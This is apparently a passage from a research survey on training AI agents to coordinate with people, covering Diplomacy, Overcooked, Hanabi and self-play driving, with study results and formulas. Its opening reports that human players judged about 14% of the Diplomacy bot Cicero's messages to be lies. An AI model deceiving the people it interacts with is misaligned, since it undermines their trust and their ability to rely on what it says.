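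In these games, unlike in the 2022 league, the people knew in advance that they would face a bot, and many learned to recognise it. They judged 14.4% of Cicero's messages to be lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. They also lied to Cicero more, sending it 273 deliberate lies, compared with 45 to other people. They sent Cicero more than twice as many messages as they sent each other, but their rate of lying to it was also higher, at about 5% of messages compared with 2%.

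## Overcooked: cooking with a human partner

The cooking game Overcooked is cooperative because two players share one kitchen and one score, whereas an agent in Diplomacy competes even with the allies it needs. Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the commercial video game to test coordination with people, and many later studies use it as a benchmark.

Each player controls a chef on a small grid. To make a soup, the players put three onions in a pot, let them cook for 20 time steps, transfer the soup to a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Both players then receive 20 points. At every step, a player can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever the chef is facing. A test game lasts 400 steps, and the score depends heavily on how the players divide the work and whether they keep out of each other's way. Each of the five layouts makes this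 difficult in a different way:

| Layout | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The players share a small space and collide easily |
| Asymmetric Advantages | One player is better placed to fill the pots, the other to deliver soup |
| Coordination Ring | The players walk around a ring and block each other if they choose opposite directions |
| Forced Coordination | Neither player can serve a soup alone |
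| Counter Circuit | Passing onions across a central counter saves a long walk around it, but players may not think of this |

### Training with copies or with a clone

Carroll and colleagues trained two kinds of agent without human data. One learned through self-play, and the other through population-based training, in which several agents play in pairs and the algorithm regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best that have slightly different training settings. A third kind of agent trained with a behaviour-cloned model of a human. It started in self-play and gradually switched to the clone as its partner, so it learned to score points alongside a player that moved somewhat like a person.

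The researchers first paired each agent with the human proxy, a second clone made from separate recordings. The self-play and population-trained agents struggled to match even the first clone, which was trained only to imitate people, not to score. The agent trained with the first clone did much better.

In the test with real people, 60 participants recruited online each played all five layouts with one of the three agents. The clone-trained agent outscored both other agents in three layouts and scored about the same as the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant, but smaller than it had been with the proxy.

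The agents' habits help explain why the gap shrank. In Cramped Room, a self-play agent carrying soup always took the same route to the serving counter, even if its partner was standing in the way. People noticed this and kept the route clear, which the proxy could not learn to do. Other habits were harder to work around. In Coordination Ring, self-play agents usually played as if everyone would walk in one direction, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. In Asymmetric Advantages, a self-play agent used only the top pot. It would wait for the person to deliver soup from that pot while the person was filling the bottom one. The clone-trained agent used both pots, and tended to follow the person's choice of direction when carrying onions.

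The clone may have helped because it taught the agent how people cook, or simply because it was erratic enough to show the agent a wider range of situations. Carroll and colleagues thought the second explanation unlikely. Population-based training should also have provided variety, yet it did no better than self-play, and their planning program could handle any position but still did badly with the proxy. But they accepted that a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance.

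### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues pursued that possibility in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021). They argue that population training provides less variety than it seems to, because agents that share a reward and train together end up playing alike. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, trains the partners separately from one another.

In the first stage, the researchers train 32 agents separately in self-play. The agents differ only in the random values their networks start with, but they can develop different conventions because they never train together. The researchers save three versions of each agent, called checkpoints: the untrained network, the agent when it reaches half of its final score, and the finished agent. This gives 96 partners from 32 training runs.

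In the second stage, the researchers freeze all 96 partners and train a new agent with them, drawing partners at random. The partners no longer learn, so the new agent has to do all the adjusting. Its network has a memory, so it can react to what its current partner has done so far. Its input doesn't include whether that partner is a person.

Strouse and colleagues tested the Fictitious Co-Play agent with 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute games with a changing series of partners. The other partners included a self-play agent, an agent from a population of 32 that trained together, and an agent trained with a human clone. After every second game, participants compared their last two partners. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soups on average than teams with any other agent, and people preferred it to the others. The clone-trained agent again did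 better than the self-play agent.

The comparison with human data was undemanding because the clones came from five recorded games per layout, and half of that data went into the proxy used for testing. Carroll and colleagues had recorded about three times as many steps per layout. The study shows that varied bots can be better training partners than a clone made from very little data, but a clone made from more data might have done better.

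### Why weak partners help

To find out which kind of variety mattered, Strouse and colleagues retrained the agent with different sets of partners. They then counted deliveries per game with test partners it had not met in training:

| Test partner | All three checkpoints | Finished agents only | Finished agents with varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Self-play agents of varied design and skill | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
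| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Removing the earlier checkpoints cut deliveries with the human proxy from 10.6 to 4.7 and made the agent significantly worse with real people. Using several network designs among the finished agents recovered part of the loss, but gave no further improvement when the earlier checkpoints were present.

A fully trained self-play agent almost always does its share of the work. An agent that has only trained with such partners can wait for them to act, and it gets little practice in what to do when a pot stays empty or someone blocks the way. This probably explains why the self-play agent made only one delivery per game with an untrained partner. People in the study moved on relatively few steps, which is unusual for a fully trained bot but common for one saved early in training. Training with an early bot makes the agent cope with a partner that is slow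 or leaves work undone, although the bot's mistakes differ from a person's.

The agent's behaviour with people fits this explanation. In every layout except Forced Coordination, it spent more time moving than the other agents, which suggests it got stuck behind people less often. In kitchens with two pots, it used its preferred pot 55.5% of the time, close to people's 57%, while the other agents relied heavily on one pot.

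Agents still have trouble with strong partners. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared Fictitious Co-Play and similar methods using a separate set of test bots. For each bot, the researchers measured how close an agent came to the score of a partner trained specifically for that bot. The agents fell further short with expert bots than with moderate ones, and larger training populations helped less with the experts. The researchers suspect that current methods generate too few different ways of playing well.

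### Generating new partners

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, try to fill such gaps with a model that can produce new partners. Their method, GAMMA, uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that learns to compress examples and reconstruct them. The encoder reads a recorded game and summarises a player's style as a code $z$ of 16 numbers. The decoder uses the code and the game so far to predict the player's next action. Training maximises

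$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid \tau)}\left[\sum_t \log p(a_t \mid z, \tau_{<t})\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid \tau)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big).$$

Here $\tau$ is the recorded game, $\tau_{<t}$ is the part of it before action $a_t$, $q$ is the encoder and $p$ is the decoder. The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second keeps the codes close to a standard bell-shaped distribution, and $\beta$ sets how strictly. A random draw from that distribution should therefore give a usable player, often with a style between those in the recordings. The cooperating agent trains with a new draw in every game.

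Liang and colleagues recruited 80 people to play one-minute games with nine agents. They used Counter Circuit and a harder version of it, Multi-strategy Counter, in which players can make onion or tomato soup and a wrong ingredient can ruin the dish. Six of the agents learned without human data. Three trained directly with a population of bots, and three trained with partners that GAMMA generated from the same populations:

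| Bot population | Counter Circuit, direct | Counter Circuit, GAMMA | Multi-strategy Counter, direct | Multi-strategy Counter, GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 26.2 | 57.9 | 34.4 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi | 56.9 | 72.2 | 27.1 | 34.7 |
| MEP | 76.2 | 81.1 | 64.0 | 88.3 |

MEP rewards a population for varied behaviour, and CoMeDi trains agents to score badly with one another so that they develop different conventions. GAMMA raised the average score in all six comparisons, although the gain for MEP on Counter Circuit was not statistically significant. The Fictitious Co-Play scores do not fairly test the original method, because this population came from eight self-play agents and the original used 32.

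GAMMA can blend the strategies in its data but may not supply one that is missing. No agent in the CoMeDi population had learned to use tomatoes, so the generated partners didn't use them either, and both versions did badly in the harder kitchen.

### Many kitchens, one partner

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues also suggested training one agent on arbitrary layouts. They thought self-play might then work better, because the agent would need more general ways of coordinating. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues did this on a large scale in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025). Their agent trains only with itself, but in kitchens randomly generated by a program that can make about $10^{17}$ of them. They excluded the five standard layouts from training, so when they tested the agent on those layouts, both the kitchen and the partner were new to it.

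A small grid game first illustrated the idea. In it, two players earn points by going to different goals. Agents trained by ordinary self-play failed when paired with an agent from another run that had learned the opposite convention, such as red going down instead of up. An agent trained with Fictitious Co-Play could adapt to either convention but did badly when the goals moved. The agent trained with randomly placed goals could handle both unfamiliar conventions and moved goals. With unfamiliar partners on a layout excluded from its training, it had a normalised score of 0.931, compared with 0.955 for an ideal player.

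Jha and colleagues argue that changing kitchens during training pushes the agent to learn how the task works instead of memorising a sequence of moves, and that what it learns also helps with new partners. Many of the conventions that cause trouble in Overcooked depend on the layout. For example, a habit of always using the top pot doesn't help in a kitchen whose only pot is on the side wall.

Eighty people then tested the agents, 40 in Counter Circuit and 40 in Coordination Ring. The agent trained across kitchens had not practised in the test kitchens, but it scored significantly higher than Fictitious Co-Play, which had. It scored lower than E3T, which had also trained there. E3T is a self-play method that makes the training partner act partly at random and teaches the agent to predict its partner's actions.

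The ranking changed when participants rated the agents as partners. They preferred the agent trained across kitchens, and rated a version with some extra training in the test kitchen significantly better than E3T. The agent trained across kitchens also collided with people least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that it gives way and adapts more readily, and that this lowers the score when the person's plan is poor.

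### Partners with human limits

People are often slow because of how they perceive and react, which is a different weakness from the unfinished training of early checkpoints. Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) tried to build this human weakness into their bots in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*. They used the game Lunar Lander instead of Overcooked. One player controls a spacecraft's main engine and the other controls its side thrusters, so neither can land it alone.

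The partner bots see the craft 80 to 110 milliseconds late on average. Their actions take another 60 to 80 milliseconds to take effect, and they then pause for 120 to 150 milliseconds before the next one. They also miss small changes in speed and tilt. The delays vary randomly from action to action, and each of the 45 bots has its own average delays and sensitivity. The bots learn to land as well as they can within these limits, and a teaming agent then trains with them.

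In a pilot, 20 people played the game alone, and the researchers compared their play with that of the bots on 22 features, such as how long they pressed each key. On a combined measure of distance, the constrained bots were closer to the people (4.12) than ordinary bots were (7.41). But two random halves of the human group were only 1.19 apart, so the constrained bots were still easy to tell from people. The constrained bots were busier, leaving both controls alone 31% of the time, compared with 45% for people. People also took 286 milliseconds to correct a tilt, more than twice as long as the constrained bots.

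It is not yet clear that training with constrained partners produces better teammates. When paired with bots from unfamiliar families, the agent trained this way did about as well as agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play and population-based training. With new constrained partners, it scored 203 and the Fictitious Co-Play agent scored 183, but only the first agent had trained with partners of that type. No person has yet played with any of these agents, although Simmons and colleagues plan a study with 100 people.

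Until then, the scores with bots are weak evidence. Wang, Zhang and colleagues ranked five Overcooked training methods by their scores with people and again by their scores with bots. With self-play bots, the correlation between the two rankings (1 means identical) was 0.70 in Coordination Ring but only 0.10 in Counter Circuit. With a human proxy, it was 0.90 and 0.60. Five methods are too few for precise estimates, but the Counter Circuit result shows that a ranking among bots can be almost useless for predicting the ranking with people.

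### High scores without teamwork

Even scores from games with real people can mislead, because one player may do most of the work. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026) measured cooperation separately from the score by counting cases in which one player's action made the other's possible and contributed to a finished soup. It counts if one player puts an onion on the counter and the other cooks it, but not if they merely pass the onion back and forth.

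The study recruited 36 people, five of them for a pilot, to play with Fictitious Co-Play and three other agents trained to work with unfamiliar partners. In Forced Coordination, where players have to hand things over, the score correlated with the number of useful exchanges at 0.81. In Counter Circuit, where each player can work alone, the correlation was only 0.19. The agent with the highest average score in Counter Circuit, 76 points, took part in fewer than two useful exchanges per game. In Forced Coordination, the same agent averaged more than 11 useful exchanges but scored lower, at 57 points.

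People tried to cooperate in Counter Circuit, but the agents failed to take up between 70% and 98% of the exchanges that people started. Fictitious Co-Play failed most often. In Forced Coordination, the range was 37% to 41%. Some of the exchanges people started in Counter Circuit may not have been attempts to cooperate, since a person may put an onion on the counter only to free their hands. But Biswas and colleagues also paired Fictitious Co-Play with a scripted partner that consistently passed onions across the counter. Fictitious Co-Play never responded, and the pair served no soup.

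The measure tracks only objects that pass between players. It doesn't count other forms of cooperation, such as stepping aside, which people seem to have liked in Jha and colleagues' agent. Even so, Biswas and colleagues' results mean that a good team score isn't enough to show that an agent responds well to people, who may have adapted to a stubborn partner or taken over its work.

An agent that scores highly also has little reason to learn teamwork during training. Biswas and colleagues therefore added a reward for useful exchanges to three of the training methods. The agents made more exchanges and their task score stayed about the same, but the researchers have only tried this in simulation.

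### How much human data adds

Liang and colleagues' study compares human data with varied bots most directly, because the remaining three of their nine agents learned from 20 to 50 recorded human games per layout. In Counter Circuit, an agent trained with an ordinary human clone scored 53.5, while the best agent trained directly with bots scored 76.2. The order reversed in the harder kitchen, where the clone-trained agent scored 85.3 and the bot-trained one scored 64.0. Human recordings seem to have been more useful where there were more strategies that the bots could miss.

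GAMMA removed that advantage without human data. The agent trained with partners generated from the MEP population scored 88.3 in the harder kitchen, slightly more than the clone-trained agent. Training GAMMA on the human games alone had mixed results, with scores of 59.7 in Counter Circuit and 77.5 in the harder kitchen, perhaps because there were so few games.

The best agent used data from both bots and humans. Liang and colleagues started with the model trained on MEP bots, trained it further on the human games, and then drew partner codes from around the average human code. The resulting agent scored 91.1 in Counter Circuit and 93.1 in the harder kitchen, which is 10 and about 5 points higher than the version that used only bots. The difference in the harder kitchen is small enough to be chance.

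Later agents trained without human data have improved further. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes one that sorts generated partners into types and estimates during play which type it is facing. In a study with 119 people, its teams scored significantly higher than those with a GAMMA agent. Both agents had learned only from bots, so the study doesn't show whether recordings of human play would have helped. *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) also reports better results with people for an agent that switches between learned skills to suit its partner.

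The studies suggest that human data helps in Overcooked, but that sufficiently varied bots can replace much of it. The game suits this approach because its conventions mostly concern which pot to use, which way to walk and who carries what, and separate training runs can discover many of them by chance. Strouse and colleagues warn that more complex games may need an unrealistically large population of partners. They also expect any method without human data to produce poor partners if the reward does not match how people approach the task.

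## Hanabi: private codes and what human teammates thought of them

Conventions in the card game Hanabi concern what messages mean, while those in Overcooked mostly concern who does what and where. Hanabi players can give almost any message almost any meaning. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) proposed the game as a test of how well agents play with both their usual team and unfamiliar partners.

In two-player Hanabi, each player holds five cards that only the other player can see. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5, and the team tries to build a stack of each colour in order. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out every matching card in the partner's hand. The team starts with eight hints and gets one back for each discard and each 5 it plays. It has three lives and loses one each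 time it plays a wrong card. The score is the number of cards played correctly, up to 25, but most researchers score a game as zero if the team loses all its lives.

Hints are scarce in Hanabi, so a team scores more if its hints convey more than their literal meaning. Two players could agree, for example, that any colour hint means "play your newest card". Agents trained by self-play develop such codes easily because both players are copies of one network, so when one starts using a code, the other soon learns it. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 agents with a strong self-play method. The agents averaged 23.97 points with copies of themselves but only 2.52 with each other. In one pair, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner read the hint as "play your second card".

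### The lever game and Other-Play

Hu and colleagues explain their remedy with a smaller game. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, they both receive its payoff, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers pay 1.0 and one pays 0.9.

Agents trained by self-play learn to pick one of the nine levers that pay 1.0, never the one that pays 0.9, because two copies of an agent can always match. But nothing distinguishes the nine levers from one another, so each training run settles on one by chance. Two separately trained agents therefore match one time in nine and earn about 0.11 on average. They would earn 0.9 if they both chose the 0.9 lever, which is the only one that players who haven't trained together can pick out from the rules alone.

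Other-Play changes the training objective so that the agent prefers the 0.9 lever:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\; J\big(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\big).$$

Here $J$ is the team's expected score, and $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' parts of the policy. $\Phi$ is the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged, such as swapping two levers that both give a reward of 1.0. The agent still trains with itself, but a random relabelling $\phi$ changes its partner's choices. A policy that picks one of the 1.0 levers therefore matches its partner only one time in nine during training too. Relabellings never change the 0.9 lever, because no other lever gives the same reward.

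Hanabi's colours are interchangeable, so each agent sees every training game with its own random recolouring. A code in which red means "play your newest card" then stops working, because the partner may see the hint as blue. With this recolouring, the average score between separately trained agents rose from 2.52 to 15.32. It reached 22.07 when the agents also learned to predict which of their cards were safe to play or discard.

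Other-Play's recolouring can't prevent a code that treats all colours alike. For example, one Other-Play agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". The method also requires the programmer to list the game's symmetries in advance.

Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 people from a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. Teams averaged 15.75 points with Other-Play and 9.15 with self-play. If a team lost all its lives, it kept the points it had scored up to then. This happened in 45% of games with Other-Play and 85% with self-play. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 points with agents from other training runs of the same design, so its score with them was a poor guide to how it would do with people.

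### Off-belief learning

A year later, *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method that removes codes without a list of symmetries. It separates what a hint literally reveals from what a player might infer from the partner's choice to give it. If a partner points out a green card, the player knows the card is green, but can conclude that it is safe to play only if the partner uses hints to point out playable cards.

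The method starts with a fixed policy $\pi_0$, usually one that acts at random, and trains a new policy $\pi_1$. The new policy interprets all past actions as if $\pi_0$ had chosen them, but plans on the assumption that both players will follow $\pi_1$ from now on. The value of a situation is therefore

$$V(h) = \sum_{g} P(g \mid h, \pi_0)\; V_1(g).$$

Here $h$ is everything the player has seen and done, and $g$ is a full history of the game, including the hidden cards. $P(g \mid h, \pi_0)$ is the probability of that full history if everyone had followed $\pi_0$ so far, and $V_1(g)$ is the average number of points the team still earns if both players follow $\pi_1$ from there. A random player has no reason for choosing one hint over another, so only the hint's literal content affects these probabilities. A private code has no value in training, because the partner takes every hint literally.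 Giving useful facts still helps the team score, because the partner will act sensibly on them.

Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob must guess which. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal with a light bulb, which doesn't affect the score, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the animal. Self-play agents use the bulb, but in some runs they learn that "on" means cat and in others that it means dog. When agents from different runs play together, they earn 10 in about half of the pairings and lose 10 in the rest. Off-belief agents remove the barrier and earn 5 with any partner from another run.

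The method can also restore inference from past actions one level at a time. A level 1 agent treats past actions as random, while a level 2 agent treats them as the choices of a level 1 player, who shares useful facts and takes good actions. If that player passes up a move that looks good, the level 2 agent can infer that the player probably knows a reason not to make it. Level 3 builds on level 2 in the same way. Hu and colleagues proved that each starting policy leads to a single result, so separate runs should agree, apart from errors in training.

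They compared the levels with other agents, using a clone of human players as the proxy:

| Agent | With a copy of itself | With another run | With the human clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

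The level 1 agent scores almost 21 points without using any conventions. Most of the further improvement with the human clone comes at level 2, when the agent starts to assume its partner acts sensibly.

### What people thought of their teammates

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) asked whether people also liked playing with a learned agent. They compared Other-Play with SmartBot, a program with hand-written rules based on common human conventions. After a practice game, 29 people played three games with each agent, in varying order and without knowing which was which. Participants rated the agent after every game and compared the two at the end.

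The agents' scores did not differ significantly. But people preferred SmartBot on all seven questions about the agents' quality, including trust, reliability and how well they understood the agent. The only question without a clear preference was about mental effort. Comments suggest that Other-Play sometimes required little effort because people had given up on working with it. One player complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

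People who scored well with Other-Play did not always prefer it. Three participants reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, and all three gave the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and only 35 with SmartBot.

The 19 experienced players rated Other-Play, the learned agent, much lower than the other agent, while the ten less experienced players gave both similar ratings after each game. MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?* reported that people "consistently hated" the learned teammate, which overstates the less experienced players' dislike. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations and that an unpredictable partner prevents this. They also point out that Other-Play's training assumes a partner prepared to play with strangers, whereas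 human players often agree on conventions beforehand and discuss games afterwards.

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger study by the same group, with 241 people and eight bots. Off-belief agents received some of the highest ratings, so people don't object to learned teammates in general. People rated Other-Play low, but this time they rated SmartBot about as low. The new participants came mainly from a general volunteer pool and may have included fewer experts.

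The team's score again correlated only weakly with the ratings (0.20, excluding a bot that moved at random). Obvious mistakes seem to have mattered more. Players could press a button to flag a bot's move as questionable, and in 43% of the card plays they flagged, the bot could have known the card was unplayable. Other-Play made this mistake relatively often even when playing with other bots.

### A common test with human proxies

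The results of these studies are hard to compare because each used different people, bots and scoring rules. Dizdarević and colleagues built their challenge to give every method the same partners. These partners are human proxies, first trained to imitate players in 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from the site hanab.live. All of these players used the H-Group conventions, a large written collection of techniques that people learn in stages and combine in different ways.

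In two-player games with a copy of itself, one clone scored zero 11% of the time and the other 18%. Training them further through self-play, while keeping their play close to the clones' style, reduced the share of zero scores to 0.1% or less. The resulting two-player proxies still predicted a human player's exact move 63% of the time, 3 and 8 percentage points less often than the clones they came from. They gave hints about as often as people did and had similar amounts of information about the cards they played. But the researchers have not yet tested them in games with people.

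The challenge releases only 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player games for training, because it is meant to encourage methods that need little human data. The first entries had these average scores:

| Method | Human games used | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief, level 4 | None | 21.04 | – |
| Agent trained with a clone | Released games | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.01 | 11.55 |
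| Other-Play | None | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Clone improved by self-play | Released games | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Ordinary self-play | None | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with written conventions | None | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 5.43 | 14.38 |
| Clone | Released games | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| *Agent trained with a clone* | *Full collection* | *22.59* | *18.80* |
| *Human proxies with each other* | *Full collection* | *22.76* | *20.86* |

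DeepSeek-R1, a language model, chose each move from a written description of the game. It played 100 games per setting instead of the usual 1,000. The researchers had no three-player version of the off-belief agent.

With two players, off-belief learning beat every method that used the released games. Fictitious Co-Play, which worked well in Overcooked, scored 7 points less than off-belief learning despite training with 144 partners. Other-Play's median score was 19, but complete failures pulled its average below that. Human data helped when there was enough of it. An agent that trained with a clone built from the full collection of human games came within 0.2 points of the proxies' own score, although the clone learned from the same games as the proxies.

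### Conventions that people have to agree on

Off-belief learning can recover conventions that follow from assuming a partner is sensible and helpful. Fukushima and Puphal measured conventions by the gap between actual play and a literal reading of the hints, and applied this measure to both people and off-belief agents. On the conventions that both groups use, people did no better than level 2. Both groups use conventions most in the middle of the game, but people also use them earlier and later than the agents do.

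Other conventions work only because players have agreed on them. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) paired agents with Dizdarević and colleagues' proxies and with Will-Hanabi, a bot that follows the basic H-Group conventions. Some of the agents were programs written by language models. Each model had two hours to write a program and improve it by having it play with copies of itself. In some runs the model was given only the rules of the game, and in others it was also given a written description of the conventions.

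| Agent | With another run | With the human proxies | With Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with more random exploration | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1, rules only | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1, with conventions | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Network guided by GPT-6 Astra's program | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

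In the first row, separate training runs agree almost perfectly with one another but do badly with both human-like partners. Agreement between runs shows only that a method produces the same conventions each time, and people may use different ones.

The off-belief agent did well with the proxies but scored only 5.19 with Will-Hanabi. One possible reason is that the proxies take account of a partner's earlier moves and learned from players who mix conventions, whereas Will-Hanabi relies on its partner following a particular set. The written description brought Claude's program close to the 21.05 points that Will-Hanabi scores with a copy of itself, but didn't raise the program's score with the proxies, perhaps because the description covered only the basic conventions.

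The network in the last row combines both approaches. It learned through self-play, with a penalty for departing from the moves of a program that GPT-6 Astra had written based on the conventions. It scored highest with both kinds of partner, without training on recorded human games.

A written description is still human data, though it is much easier to collect than 100,000 games. Even the program written from the rules alone had some human influence, because language models learn from text that people write. When Chirra and colleagues asked four models to recall the basic H-Group conventions, the models scored 83% to 89% of the available points.

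People can also settle on new conventions during a game, and Hu and colleagues note that off-belief learning does not capture this. Written conventions help only with people who know them. The agents in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* learned from human games. They outscored human experts when each played with a varied group of strangers, but the experts did better with other experts.

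## Driving: self-play with a small amount of human data

Unlike Hanabi players, who share one score, drivers have separate destinations. But a crash stops everyone involved, so drivers rely on shared conventions about which side to drive on, who goes first at a junction and how much room to leave. Driving is what game theorists call a mixed-motive game, because it combines private and common interests. The zero-sum guarantee doesn't apply to it, and a driving agent trained by self-play can learn conventions that work only with copies of itself.

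In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) point out that cars trained through self-play may settle on the wrong side of the road and may also drive much closer together than human comfort and reaction times allow.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, found a less obvious example when they trained self-play drivers on a map of Tartu, Estonia. They set up 63 scenes in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide unless one gave way. The cars never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the scenes. Hiding the stop line on the side road changed the outcome in only one scene. The training reward had no term for giving way at stop lines, so the cars had decided who went first in some other way. That works between copies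 of the same driver, but a person on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

### Anchoring self-play to human driving

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured how much human driving data self-play needs to avoid such conventions. The simulated scenes come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of nine-second traffic recordings. Each recording supplies the road layout, starting positions and destinations. One policy controls all the cars, cyclists and pedestrians. An agent receives +1 for reaching its destination, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. The reward has no terms for lanes, speed or right of way.

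Human conventions come in through an anchor policy, as in piKL. The researchers trained the anchor by behaviour cloning on 67, 200, 1,200 or 12,000 recordings. They used only the path of the Waymo car that made the recording, which had an expert human driver and the cleanest data. At nine seconds each, this gives about 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 3 hours or 30 hours of driving. They then froze the anchor $\tau$ and trained a new policy $\pi_\theta$ from scratch by self-play, minimising

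$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PPO}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \rho_{\pi_\theta}}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o)\big)\right].$$

The first term is the loss of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The second is the penalty for departing from the anchor, averaged over the observations $o$ that the policy receives while driving. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.075. The order of the two policies in the divergence is reversed from piKL, so the penalty grows when the car rarely takes actions that are common among human drivers.

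Training ran for 20 billion steps of a tenth of a second each, or about 63 years of driving, and took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. Cornelisse and Vinitsky had tried the idea in 2024 with 30 minutes of human data, but their simulator was slower and limited them to about 140 million steps. In their tests, the penalty cut the rate of collisions with replayed human traffic from 27.3% to 14.7%.

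The anchor itself drives poorly. With replayed traffic, the 30-minute clone reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road in only 37% of runs, compared with 97% for the policy trained with it as an anchor.

### What the human data changed

Cornelisse and colleagues tested the policies on 10,000 new scenes. In one test, copies of the policy controlled all road users. In the other, called human replay, the policy controlled one car and the others repeated their recorded movements. A collision counted as the car's fault if the other vehicle was in front of it and the car was moving towards it. The score was the share of runs in which the car arrived without colliding or leaving the road.

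| Human driving data | Collisions among copies | All collisions, replay | At-fault collisions, replay | Left the road, replay | Score, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 0.967 |
| 10 minutes | 1.0% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 0.941 |
| 30 minutes | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.968 |
| 3 hours | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.973 |
| 30 hours | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 0.976 |

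With 30 minutes of human data, the car caused a third as many collisions as with none, and adding more data made little difference. Human data also reduced the share of at-fault collisions that changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, from 23.3% to 2.0%. The risk of serious injury rises sharply at speed changes of that size.

Much of this comes from slower driving. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, so a self-play driver gains by arriving as early as possible. The cars took 38 steps on average to finish without an anchor and 64 with one. The anchored cars also kept larger gaps and gave way at junctions.

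Adding 30 minutes of human data raised the overall score only from 0.967 to 0.968. The score improved much less than the at-fault rate because the car trained with that data left the road more than twice as often.

With ten minutes of human data, at-fault collisions fell but total collisions rose from 2.7% to 3.9%, so collisions that were not the car's fault must have risen from about 0.6% to 2.5%. The anchor was probably too weak, since it predicted human actions much less accurately than the 30-minute anchor did. The test may also have contributed. A replayed car doesn't brake, so it will hit a car that hesitates where the recorded driver kept going. A fast car that reaches its destination early leaves the scene and can no longer be hit.

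The 30 minutes include only the driving that the anchor copied. The road layouts, starting positions and destinations came from up to 50,000 recordings. Training on only ten scenes with the same 30-minute anchor raised the at-fault rate from 0.7% to 14%.

The method needs far less human driving data than pure imitation does. SMART, a leading imitation model, was trained on the whole dataset, which Cornelisse and colleagues count as 52 days of driving, and it caused collisions in 1.6% of replay runs. It was not safer than the anchored policies, though its driving resembled the recordings more closely (it scored 0.755 for similarity, compared with 0.725).

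### GIGAFLOW: a designed reward and varied drivers

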